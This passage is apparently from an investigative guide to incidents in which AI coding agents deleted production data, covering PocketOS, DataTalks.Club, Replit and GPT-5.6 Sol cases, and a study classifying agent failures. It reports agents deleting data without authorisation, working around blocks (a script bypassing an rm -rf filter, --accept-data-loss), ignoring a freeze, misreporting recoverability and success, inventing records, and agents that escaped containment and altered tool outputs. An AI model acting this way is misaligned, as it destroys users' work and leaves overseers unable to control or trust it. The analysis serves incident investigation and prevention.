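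Later retellings introduced errors that neither first-hand account supports. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls the token "an AWS key", which would be a key for Amazon's cloud. An investigator who relied on that version would ask the wrong company for logs. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes Anthropic as operating Cursor, and Leib describes Cursor as Railway's editor.

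Railway's descriptions of the fault also vary. Cooper and Abdelwahab attribute it to a "legacy" endpoint, which suggests a neglected part of the system. The changelog describes a broader fault, in which `volumeDelete` removed volumes immediately, with no recovery path. A reply on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, likewise says that the company changed the delete operation itself. The risk therefore probably extended to any script whose token had sufficient permissions.

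Finally, Crane believed that the backups were gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the request only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups". Cooper mentions both kinds without saying which one PocketOS's data was recovered from. Neither kind helped Crane on Saturday, because PocketOS could not access them.

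### Contributing factors and the removal test

An investigator can test whether a condition contributed to an incident by imagining the incident without it, with everything else unchanged. If the loss would have been just as large, the condition was not a contributing factor. The table applies this test to the PocketOS deletion.

| Condition | Likely result without it |
|---|---|
| The agent requested a deletion that nobody had asked for | No loss |
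| The agent could read a file containing a working token | No loss, unless it found another credential |
| The token could delete production volumes | No loss |
| No person stopped the command before it ran | Probably no loss |
| The API deleted volumes immediately | A short interruption |
| Backups became unavailable together with the volume | Loss of the data since the last backup |
| PocketOS had no recent copy outside Railway | Loss of the data since the last copy |
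| Railway took about two days to restore the data | The same deletion, but a much shorter disruption |
| Work on staging led to the ID of a production volume | Unknown |

The test depends on how well the investigator chooses the alternative. A narrower token, for example, may not have been a workable remedy. Crane's token was for managing custom domains, which probably belonged to the live service, and the narrowest token type in Railway's *Public API* covers one environment of one project. A token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. A staging token would have prevented the deletion but could not have managed the live domains.

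A limit on operations would have worked better, and Railway may already have had one. According to Railway's *Feedback* page on user roles, as it stood a week before the incident, a "Member" can configure services but cannot delete volumes. According to a reply in the thread on read-only access, tokens should inherit their user's role. If they do, a token created from a Member's account could not have deleted the volume. This also casts doubt on Crane's statement that Railway's API had no role-based access control, though nobody has reported testing whether tokens inherit these limits.

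Crane does not mention whether Cursor was set to run commands automatically, so it is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor delete files*, an agent cannot run a destructive shell command by itself if the user limits automatic execution to read-only commands. With that setting, the developer would have seen a request containing `volumeDelete` and an ID made of letters and digits. `volumeDelete` should have been enough to make the developer question the request, although the ID would not have shown that the volume belonged to production. If a developer did see the request and approved it, PocketOS needs to improve its reviews rather than add an approval step.

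The slow recovery probably caused most of the disruption, though it received little attention in news coverage. Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes, and the repair took half an hour once Cooper was involved. If the right person had started immediately, PocketOS might have had its data back on Friday. Instead, Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from data that Railway could restore.

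Some of the conditions that Crane blames do not pass the test. One is Railway's promotion of its MCP server, which connects AI tools to Railway through a standard interface. The agent did not use that server and sent its request directly to the API. Crane also stresses that PocketOS was paying for the flagship model. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that Opus 4.6 was no longer the flagship by mid-April, but there is no evidence that its successor would have acted differently.

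Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both failed. But the rule quoted in the agent's later explanation forbids destructive git commands, such as a forced push that overwrites the shared history of the code, and does not cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. A rule that covered all deletions might have changed what the model requested, though the harness would not have enforced it.

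### Corrective actions and what changed

Each factor suggests an action, and a useful action has an owner and a way to check that it works. For PocketOS, the list would be:

- Revoke the token, search every developer's machine for others, and confirm that the old one no longer works.
- Manage domains from an account that cannot delete volumes, and test this by trying to delete a disposable one.
- Set Cursor to wait for approval before any command that changes something outside the project folder.
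- Copy the database every day to a different provider, under credentials that no agent can read, and load a copy regularly to prove that it works.
- Find out how the agent obtained the production volume's ID, and close that route.

PocketOS has not said whether it did any of this. In the first days after the deletion, Crane described rebuilding records, documenting events and working with Railway on its tools, and he told ABC News that he would still use AI every day. Cursor has not announced any changes in response to the incident either. It would first need to establish whether the protections it advertises were switched on and, if so, why they did not stop the request.

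Railway now delays volume deletions through the API by 48 hours, as it already did in the dashboard, and it also delays the deletion of the backups. This is the strongest of the known fixes, because it works whether a person, a script or an agent sends the request. But someone has to notice the deletion within two days, and a company that is closed at weekends could easily miss one requested on a Friday afternoon.

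The remedy for tokens is weaker. Abdelwahab promised to review how users choose them. In June 2026, Railway's documentation still listed tokens scoped by account, workspace or environment, with no read-only option. By August, the company was advising developers to pick "the narrowest token that does the job".

Some of the safeguards that Railway discussed after the deletion would not have prevented it. Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails on the Monday, but Railway's release history lists it under 3 April, three weeks before the incident. According to Abdelwahab, its two policies restrict public domains and network proxies, neither of which involves deleting a volume.

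On 15 May, Railway added point-in-time recovery for Postgres databases, which lets customers return a database to a chosen moment. According to Railway's *Point in time recovery*, the MySQL version sends the database's log of changes to a storage bucket every minute and a full backup every day, and Railway keeps both for seven days. A customer would then lose about a minute of data rather than months. But the feature is optional and the bucket is also at Railway, so customers would need to check whether a token that can delete the database can also delete the bucket.

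Other Railway customers may not get the kind of rescue PocketOS received. In August 2026, a user who had lost production data asked for help in the thread *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* (2026). Railway's support bot replied, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." On 4 December, Railway's *Backups* page still carried a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

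### The agent's "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply opened by quoting an instruction, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", then listed the rules the agent had broken. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". PC Gamer went further and concluded that the AI knew it was acting against its guidelines.

The reply cannot support that conclusion, because the model wrote it afterwards from the conversation, not from memory. That conversation presumably contained the instructions, the deletion and a question from Crane implying that something had gone badly wrong. A model is likely to respond to such a conversation with an apology that lists broken rules, whatever led to the deletion.

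Parts of the reply are still useful because an investigator can check them. The session record would confirm or refute its claims that nobody asked for a deletion and that the agent did not read Railway's documentation first. PocketOS can also search its project files for the instructions the reply quotes. The reply's wording needs checking too. Gizmodo's *Claude Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reports odd punctuation and spacing in the published version, which may come from copying and pasting.

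According to the reply, the agent "guessed" that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. This statement would explain the incident, but it is the hardest to verify. It may be right, but anyone would suppose the same after reading the log, so it adds almost no evidence of what led to the command.

Research on models' explanations supports this caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models wrote this reasoning before answering, so it was more likely to be accurate than an explanation requested afterwards.

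*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It found that one pathway estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, which did not match the computation.

Other studies give more reason to trust self-reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, so models may have some limited access to their own states. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to report its own rule-breaking.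 Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, it broke a rule and failed to report it in only 4.4% of cases on average. But that training rewarded honest reports of what the model had done, and nothing suggests that the PocketOS agent was trained this way.

All four experiments used models older than Opus 4.6 and mostly short, artificial tasks, so their percentages do not apply directly to a long coding session like the one at PocketOS. But they show that a model can explain its behavior fluently and still be wrong about what caused it. Agents' statements about the state of a system also need checking. In 2025, an agent on the Replit platform wrongly told its user that a deleted database could not be recovered.

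### Records that would settle the open questions

The companies involved may still hold better evidence than the confession:

- Cursor's session record would show which files the agent opened, what text the model produced before the request, and where the volume's ID first appeared. Together with the permission settings from that afternoon, it would also show whether anyone approved the command.
- Railway's request log for the token would show whether the agent first asked for a list of volumes, and exactly when it sent the deletion. It might also explain what the famous nine seconds measure, since Crane's post does not specify when the clock started.
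- The project's configuration on 24 April would show whether staging and production shared a volume.
- Railway's backup and support records would show which copy it restored, how old that copy was, and when someone first tried to recover it.

The text and commands that preceded the deletion in the session record might also show why the agent saw deletion as a fix. The standard Postgres container image sets the password only when its storage is empty, so developers often fix a password mismatch on a test system by deleting the volume and starting again. If the mismatched credential was a database password, the agent may have followed that procedure with the wrong volume, though nothing published so far confirms this.

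The source of the volume's ID matters most for prevention, because each possible source requires a different fix. If staging and production shared a volume, PocketOS has to separate them, since even a staging token might have destroyed the live data. If the agent used Crane's token to list every volume in the account and then sent the wrong ID, a token restricted to staging would have kept the production volume off the list. If the ID came from an old configuration file, someone needs to correct the file before another agent or a new employee relies on it.

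## How agents come to destroy data: sequences that recur

The PocketOS agent hit an error on a routine task and worked around it instead of stopping. Accounts of other deletions describe that sequence and three more: the agent acts on wrong assumptions about its environment, stops following a standing instruction, or misreports what happened. One incident can involve several of these, so an investigator should check the session record for all four.

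### A wrong picture of the environment

Many of these deletions begin as cleanup. A user asks an agent to remove duplicates or old copies, or the agent starts tidying up without being asked. The command would be harmless if it affected only the intended target, but it deletes other data.

DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering, lost its course platform this way in February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was moving a separate website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and added it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code recommended keeping the two apart, but Grigorev overruled it. He had also changed computers recently, and the state file, Terraform's record of what it manages, was still on the old one. The postmortem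 gives this order of events:

1. At about 10 PM on 26 February, the agent starts deploying the website from the new computer. Without the state file, Terraform has no record of the existing infrastructure and begins building all of it again.
2. Grigorev notices the long list of new resources and cancels the run, but some duplicates already exist.
3. He tells the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
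4. Meanwhile, he copies the old Terraform folder to the new computer as an archive and points the agent to it for comparison.
5. The agent unpacks the archive, and the old state file replaces the current one. Grigorev does not notice.
6. The agent reports that it cannot finish the job with the command-line tool and that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev lets it proceed.
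7. At about 11 PM, `destroy` removes the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

Before step 5, the agent's proposal would have been reasonable. The state file on the new computer recorded only what the cancelled run had created, so `destroy` would have removed only the duplicates. The archive changed what the same command would delete. Terraform normally lists what it will remove and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which suggests that this run skipped the confirmation.

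In an interview with the incident-management company Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, and that he had told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. His two accounts differ in places. For example, in the interview he has the agent calling it "boring" to delete resources one by one, while in the postmortem he quotes a technical reason. He wrote the postmortem within about ten days of the deletion, so its wording is probably more reliable, but only the session file could confirm what the agent wrote.

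The deletion request also removed the database's automated snapshots. Grigorev could see in the event log that a backup had run at 2 AM, but he couldn't open it. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. If it was the 2 AM snapshot, it would not include work students submitted in the next 21 hours, though Grigorev says AWS restored everything.

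Fortune (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but `destroy` could delete the production database only after the old state file was in place.

In September 2026, Claude Code deleted a developer's original files while rebuilding a test copy. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the loss from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account in Russian, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds details in Ukrainian. The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing stock-options data, making the fixes in a copy of the project, which he called the mirror, and leaving the originals alone. Ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the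 mirror. The existing script could not update it in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that deleted the old copy first.

The mirror contained 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows folder entry that redirects to a folder elsewhere on the disk, so programs see that folder's files as if they were inside the junction. To clean up safely, a script must recognise each junction and remove only the redirection. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the working files in the folders they led to, leaving the junctions themselves in place.

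The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror, and the developer says the other 48,218 were in the live project. The agent then told him to stop and read its message, which included the admission quoted in the headline of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). By then the script had finished its 103-second run. It had also damaged the folder where the version-control program Git keeps earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

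SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* presents the case as a warning about production code, although the reports describe a developer's working project rather than a service with users. Linux production servers carry a similar risk, because symbolic links also make a folder stored elsewhere appear local.

Several developers lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, soon after OpenAI introduced it as its new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. In one, Joey Kudish said that Sol completed his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of a job, and the subagent started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered from backups.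 A subagent may have little information about the task beyond what the main agent passes to it, so it may be unable to detect a bad path.

Another developer, Matt Shumer, lost almost all the files on his Mac while using Codex in full-access mode. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he said the likely cause is that the model tries to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder, then deletes the real home directory by mistake.

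The variable `$HOME` normally holds the path of the user's home directory. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaces the variable with its value before running a command. An agent might set `$HOME` to a temporary folder, work there, and then run `rm -rf "$HOME"` to delete the folder and everything in it. If the harness runs that last command in a new shell, `$HOME` may have its original value again, and the command would then delete the user's own files. Sottiaux's statement does not give the actual commands, so this is only one way the mistake could happen. The damage comes from deleting the folder that `$HOME` refers to. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says that the model cleared the variable, but clearing a variable does not delete any files.

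The shell treats the character `~` in much the same way. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, describes a report from November 2025 in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to delete that folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced `~` with the path of the home directory. Quotation marks around the character would have prevented the replacement.

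OpenAI patched Codex in August to verify the target of a deletion, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), but users of other vendors' agents reported similar losses that month. Campbell (2026) shared a developer's post about Claude running `rm -rf` on a home directory to test a sandbox it was building, but the sandbox did not work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* appears to concern the same event and attributes the deletion to a "variable collision". The developer said the model was Fable, but according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to Opus 4.8 before the deletion. The session record is therefore a more reliable source for the model's name than the user's memory. In another case, Claude Opus 5 mistook the home directory for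 a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

The `$HOME` explanation doesn't cover the Sol case in which Bruno Lemos lost a production database. According to a Chinese-language report, *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), Lemos had asked for a small set of test data to run his application locally. Sol produced it, ran end-to-end tests and then began clearing data. Ticong quotes Sol's message that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Such tests often empty the database tables so that each run starts from a known state. That is harmless with a test database, but these tests evidently connected to production. Sol could not restore the automatic backup, but Lemos had fortunately made one by hand an hour earlier.

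A settings file can also send a routine database command to production. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code to change a single field, and the request ended with 87 tables deleted. The project's `.env` file, which holds connection settings, pointed at the production database.

An agent can also misjudge how much of the work is done. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reports that a Codex user lost an entire project in April 2026 after the agent judged a rewrite from Python to Go "complete enough" for cleanup. Vaughan names the model as Sol, but Sol wasn't released until the summer, so it must have been a different model.

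An investigator can find this sequence in a session record by comparing what the agent had evidence of before the harmful command with what the command affected. At DataTalks.Club, the useful evidence would be the contents of the state file when `destroy` ran. In the junction case, it would be the destination of each of the 614 links. The agent's description of the command is less useful, because the agent may describe the intended target accurately and still run a command that affects more than that target.

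### A standing instruction loses its hold

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", an order to change nothing. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty and ignored his instruction to wait for human approval.

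The word "panicked" explains little, for the same reason that the PocketOS confession did. But the empty queries are worth checking because they would appear in the session record. If the queries returned no rows from a full database, the agent may have connected to the wrong database or written the queries incorrectly. It might then have treated the database as broken or empty and tried to rebuild it, though nothing published confirms this explanation.

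The word "freeze" may also have misled Lemkin. At many companies, a code freeze is a setting that makes the release system reject changes until somebody lifts the freeze. Lemkin's freeze evidently did not stop the agent from running commands against the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had been working in development when it deleted production data. The company then automatically separated development and production databases and began work on a mode for planning without changing code. These responses suggest that the freeze had been only text in the conversation.

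The OpenClaw case may have a different explanation. OpenClaw is an open-source agent harness that people also use for personal tasks such as email. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenClaw agent that mistakenly deleted the emails of a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The deletion reportedly came after the harness had summarised the conversation history. If so, the user's restrictions may no longer have been in the prompt when the model requested the deletions.

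Hua and colleagues say nothing about a summary, so this explanation needs checking against the session record. The order of events is not enough, because a summary may keep an instruction that the model then fails to follow. An investigator can test the explanation in three steps:

1. Find the user's instruction in the session file and copy its exact wording.
2. Find the summary that the harness put in place of the earlier messages, and check whether the instruction is there, missing or weakened. "Ask before deleting anything" might become "the user wants the inbox cleaned up carefully".
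3. Reconstruct the prompt for the first harmful request. The harness may have added the instruction again from a project file.

If the instruction was missing, the user could have kept it in a file that the harness reloads after each summary. If it was present, reloading it would probably not have helped, so the deployer needs a restriction that works even when the model ignores the instruction.

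At DataTalks.Club and in the 48,000-file case, the users had told the agent to leave production or the originals alone. Those instructions may have remained in the prompt without protecting the data, because `terraform destroy` looked like a way to delete duplicates and the replacement script looked like a way to delete an old mirror. A model can produce either command while its other output still refers to the restriction. Repeating "do not touch production" would not have shown that the command would affect production.

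An instruction can also fail because it covers too little. According to Ticong, the GPT-5.6 system card warned that Sol could assume actions are allowed unless the user explicitly prohibits them. Such a model may go beyond a narrow permission. Docker describes an example from early 2026 involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Nick Davidov let it delete temporary Office files while it organised his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos. A user who permits one kind of deletion may think they have forbidden all others without having written that in the prompt.

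### The agent misreports what happened

After deleting Lemkin's database, the Replit agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement and would do so in future.

The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion. The agent described the lost data as months of work, and a user who believed the statement might have started rebuilding everything from other sources. Many backups expire, so if a service keeps copies for seven days, as Railway now does for some databases, a user who spends eight days rebuilding will lose a copy they could have restored. The user might also delete the "empty" project, or start again in the same database and make the old data harder to restore. Grigorev was in a similar position when the AWS console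 showed no snapshots, but he asked AWS, and AWS found one.

Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented data, including records of people who did not exist. Fortune's report does not mention this, but it matters because invented records can hide a deletion. Suppose an agent deletes a table of 1,200 customers and a later command inserts 1,200 plausible names. A monitor that counts rows will not detect the change, and the application will still load. Somebody may notice only when a customer cannot log in, and by then the nightly backups made since the deletion will contain the invented customers. If those backups have replaced all the older ones, the real data is gone. Even if an older backup survives, someone has to separate the invented rows from any real customers who joined after the deletion.

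A false report of success can also lead to data loss. Vaughan cites a case from the GPT-5.6 system card in which Sol falsely reported that a calculation "had been computed and verified." A deployer who accepts such a report about a backup or migration may then delete the original data.

Some agents have reported damage accurately. In the 48,000-file case, the agent correctly said that it had broken something. According to 鹭羽, Sol told Shumer that it had caused a serious loss of local data, and that it had stopped a process that was still running but many files were already gone. When Grigorev asked where his database was, Claude replied that it had been deleted. These reports gave the users early warning, so ignoring everything an agent reports would also be a mistake. But a report that something is missing is easier to trust than a report that nobody can restore it. An agent can check whether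 a table exists with one query, while recoverability may depend on copies that neither the agent nor the user can see.

The investigator should therefore check each of the agent's statements against a system that the agent cannot change, such as the hosting company's request log or a backup in a separate account. The session record may not be enough, because a record that an agent can edit is not independent evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that had escaped containment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. Those agents behaved very differently from an ordinary assistant that makes a mistake during cleanup, and the cases described here show no sign of such tampering.

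People can easily neglect this distinction during recovery because they need answers quickly and the agent can provide them. A better first step is to stop the agent, so that it cannot write anything else to the damaged system, and ask the provider which copies it still has.

### The agent meets an obstacle and works around it

The agent in the PocketOS deletion hit a credential mismatch and found another way to continue, and other agents have responded to obstacles in the same way. The clearest example comes from OpenAI's own use of Sol, which 鹭羽 and Ticong describe based on the system card. A user asked the agent to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them in the specified location, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the processes running on them and force-deleted the working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and admitted that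 uncommitted work on one machine might be lost.

The failed search could have meant that the machines were already gone, that the numbers were wrong, or that the agent was looking in the wrong place. None of these possibilities justified deleting three other machines. The user had approved deleting three specific machines, not any three, so an engineer given the same request would probably have asked which ones the user meant.

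When a test fails, the developer wants the agent to try something else. A "Machine not found" error reaches the model the same way as a failed test, and nothing in the loop marks it as a reason to stop. The agent has to ask the user a question instead of making another tool call, and in these cases it did not.

At DataTalks.Club, the agent announced that it could not delete some resources and would use `destroy` instead. The command-line tool deleted named resources, while `destroy` covered everything in the state file. In the 48,000-file case, the existing script could not update the mirror in place, and the agent wrote one that deleted everything first. An in-place update would have changed some files, but the new script was meant to remove an entire copy. In both cases, the substitute could affect more than the command it replaced. Comparing the last failed command with the harmful one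 will often show the investigator where the risk increased.

Sometimes the error message includes the workaround. Prisma's tool used to stop with a warning when a database change would lose data. If no person was at the keyboard, the error text included instructions for continuing: "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". The agent in the 87-table case bypassed the warning. Prisma attributes this to the agent pursuing a successful exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes without error. That is a guess, but the design problem is clear without it. The message was written for a developer who could judge whether the data mattered, but it served as an instruction to an agent.

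An obstacle can also be a deliberate restriction. Vaughan lists a case from OpenAI's internal testing in which Sol used unauthorised credentials from a hidden cache. Grigorev recalls a post about a user who had blocked `rm -rf` in Codex, after which the agent wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. The anecdote is second-hand and the user is unnamed, so it is weak evidence that this happened, but the method would work wherever a filter checks only the text of shell commands. Investigators need to know whether the agent hit a technical fault or a refusal, because a second attempt may be legitimate after a fault but circumvents someone's decision after a refusal.

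Some deletions happened without the agent meeting an obstacle. Kudish's task was already complete when Sol began cleaning up, and Lemos had received his test data before Sol cleared the tables. In both cases, Sol should have stopped when the requested work was done. An investigator can mark that point in the session record and look for a separate justification for each later command.

The stopping points also differ in who could have used them. Grigorev read the proposal to run `destroy` and could have asked for a list of what it would remove. The developer with the mirror had no such chance once the script was running, because it finished in under two minutes and the warning came afterwards. In the virtual machine case, only the agent had the result of the failed search until the user noticed what the agent had done. An investigator should therefore record when each piece of information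 became available and to whom, because it is fair to criticize a user for not stopping the agent only if the user could have seen the problem in time.

The table compares the cases. The mistaken beliefs are inferred from the commands and messages, except where the agent or user stated them.

| Case | Trigger | Mistaken belief | Harmful action | Stopping point missed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
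| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The agent could not delete some duplicates one by one | The state file covered only the duplicates | `terraform destroy` | Reading the list of resources before approving | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | The existing script could not update the mirror | Everything inside the mirror belonged to it | A new script followed junctions and deleted the originals | Checking for junctions before running the script | None reported; Git's stored contents were lost |
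| Sol, Shumer, July 2026 | Cleanup of a temporary folder, on OpenAI's explanation | `$HOME` referred to the temporary folder | `rm -rf` on the home directory | Displaying the full path before deleting | None reported |
| Sol, Kudish, July 2026 | Unrequested cleanup after the task | The path given to the subagent was correct | The subagent deleted files from the home directory | The end of the requested task | Kudish used backups |
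| Sol, Lemos, July 2026 | End-to-end tests after the task | The tests used a test database | Tests and cleanup emptied production tables | Checking the database connection | Lemos had an hour-old manual backup |
| Sol, virtual machines, before release | The agent could not find the three named machines | Three other machines were acceptable substitutes | Stopped processes and force-deleted working copies | The failed search | Some uncommitted work may be lost |
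| Replit, July 2025 | Empty query results, by the agent's account | Unknown | Deleted the production database during a freeze | The instruction to wait for approval | Lemkin recovered the data after the agent said a rollback would fail |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | A summary of the conversation history, reportedly | Possibly that the user had authorised the deletions | Deleted emails | Asking before the first deletion | Unknown |

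## Classifying and counting failures

A table is enough to compare eight deletions, but comparing 500 requires a fixed set of labels. Someone has to decide, for example, whether an agent that removes failing tests and then reports success has deleted data, broken an instruction or made a false report. Researchers put the labels, their definitions and the rules for applying them in a codebook, and they call applying it "coding".

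### How to code an incident

A useful record covers the task, what the agent did, the harm, its severity and the likely cause, with evidence for each entry. Jarmak recommends developing failure labels from an organisation's own session records. Reviewers should read at least 100 of them from start to finish, including apparent successes, take free-form notes, and then group the notes into five to ten themes. Jarmak concedes that the figure of 100 is a rule of thumb and that no controlled study shows this procedure improves an agent system.

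One run often contains several failures. An agent may choose a wrong plan, edit the wrong module, run a test from the wrong folder and misread the result. Multi-label coding records all four, but it gives extra weight to long runs, which have more time to accumulate labels. Jarmak therefore keeps every label as a description but counts only the first failure that materially changed the run's chance of success. To find it, the reviewer asks whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if a given step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. If it could, that step is probably a symptom. This question resembles the removal test for PocketOS, but it selects a single early step, so it does not replace a postmortem's full list of contributing factors.

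Two people should code the same incidents separately to check that the definitions are clear. The percentage on which they agree can mislead when one label is very common. If each coder marks 90 of 100 incidents "no data loss", they would agree on about 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A high kappa shows that the coders were consistent, but the reports themselves could still be inaccurate. When coders keep disagreeing about the same kind of case, Jarmak advises revising the definition or checking whether the record contains enough evidence to decide.

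### 547 failures from GitHub issues

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) classified complaints that users posted on GitHub. They considered 19 systems but dropped six agent frameworks, whose issue trackers mostly contained interface bugs, local setup errors and API problems. The other 13 systems, including Claude Code, had 16,586 GitHub issues. Votes by three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates. The first author and two annotators then read the candidates and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational impact. They confirmed 547 safety failures, about 3% of the original issues.

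The first draft of the codebook came from 185 research papers on failures of code-writing models. The first author tested it on 118 issues and added labels for anything it did not cover. The two annotators practised on 100 issues, then coded sets of 30 and 39 on their own, reaching kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the first author's labels. All three coded the remaining issues and settled disagreements by discussion. They also merged narrow labels, such as infinite loops and memory leaks, which both became "resource exhaustion". The final scheme has 33 risk types in seven dimensions, including system safety, security and privacy, and trust and transparency.

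The high kappas show that the annotators had learned the first author's definitions. They say little about rare labels, since some risk types have only one or two cases among the 547. The most common types are:

| Risk type | Incidents | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 40.4% | The agent breaks an explicit instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | The agent permanently deletes data, code or system files without authorisation |
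| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% | The agent gets around an access limit |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | The agent loses track of earlier constraints or the state of the project |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | The agent says it did something without evidence that it did |
| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | The agent also produces false evidence, such as an invented test log |

Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" and "fabrication" to describe the output, and say they make no claim about intent. Their summary lists deception among the top four threats, although contextual forgetting has three more cases. Only two of the 185 papers covered constraint violations, and none covered destructive operations or authorisation bypass, so earlier research gave little warning of the problems users complained about most often.

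The shares overlap because one incident can receive several labels. An incident in which an agent deletes a folder after the user forbade it, for example, receives two. The published counts add up to more than 990 labels, or about 1.8 per incident. The top three shares add up to 83.2%, which would be the share of incidents affected if no incident had more than one of those labels. If the labels overlapped as much as possible, the share would be 40.4%. The three types may account for the majority of failures, as Al Hasan and Biswas write, but the totals alone do not establish it.

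### Severity, tasks and causes

Al Hasan and Biswas grade severity from 1 to 5, based on the damage and the effort needed to repair it. A 5 means immediate, irreversible harm, a 4 means severe harm that takes extensive manual work to repair, and a 3 covers silent damage, such as security checks the agent commented out. They graded 150 incidents as 5 and 176 as 4, together nearly 60% of the incidents.

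Those grades each cover a wide range of harm. One example of a 5 is an agent that set up a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, which the developer noticed six months later when the bill had reached $2,400. The permanent loss of a company's main database could also score no higher than 5. A grade can also depend on when it is assigned. PocketOS would probably have received a 5 on the Saturday, when its data seemed to be gone, and a 4 after Railway restored it. An investigator should therefore record the harm itself, such as the hours of disruption or the number of records lost, next to the grade. Grades from different scales are not comparable. Vaughan notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 puts unauthorised destructive actions at severity 3 on the company's own scale.

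The 60% also comes from a sample of complaints, which over-represents severe failures, and the filtering removed bugs without operational impact.

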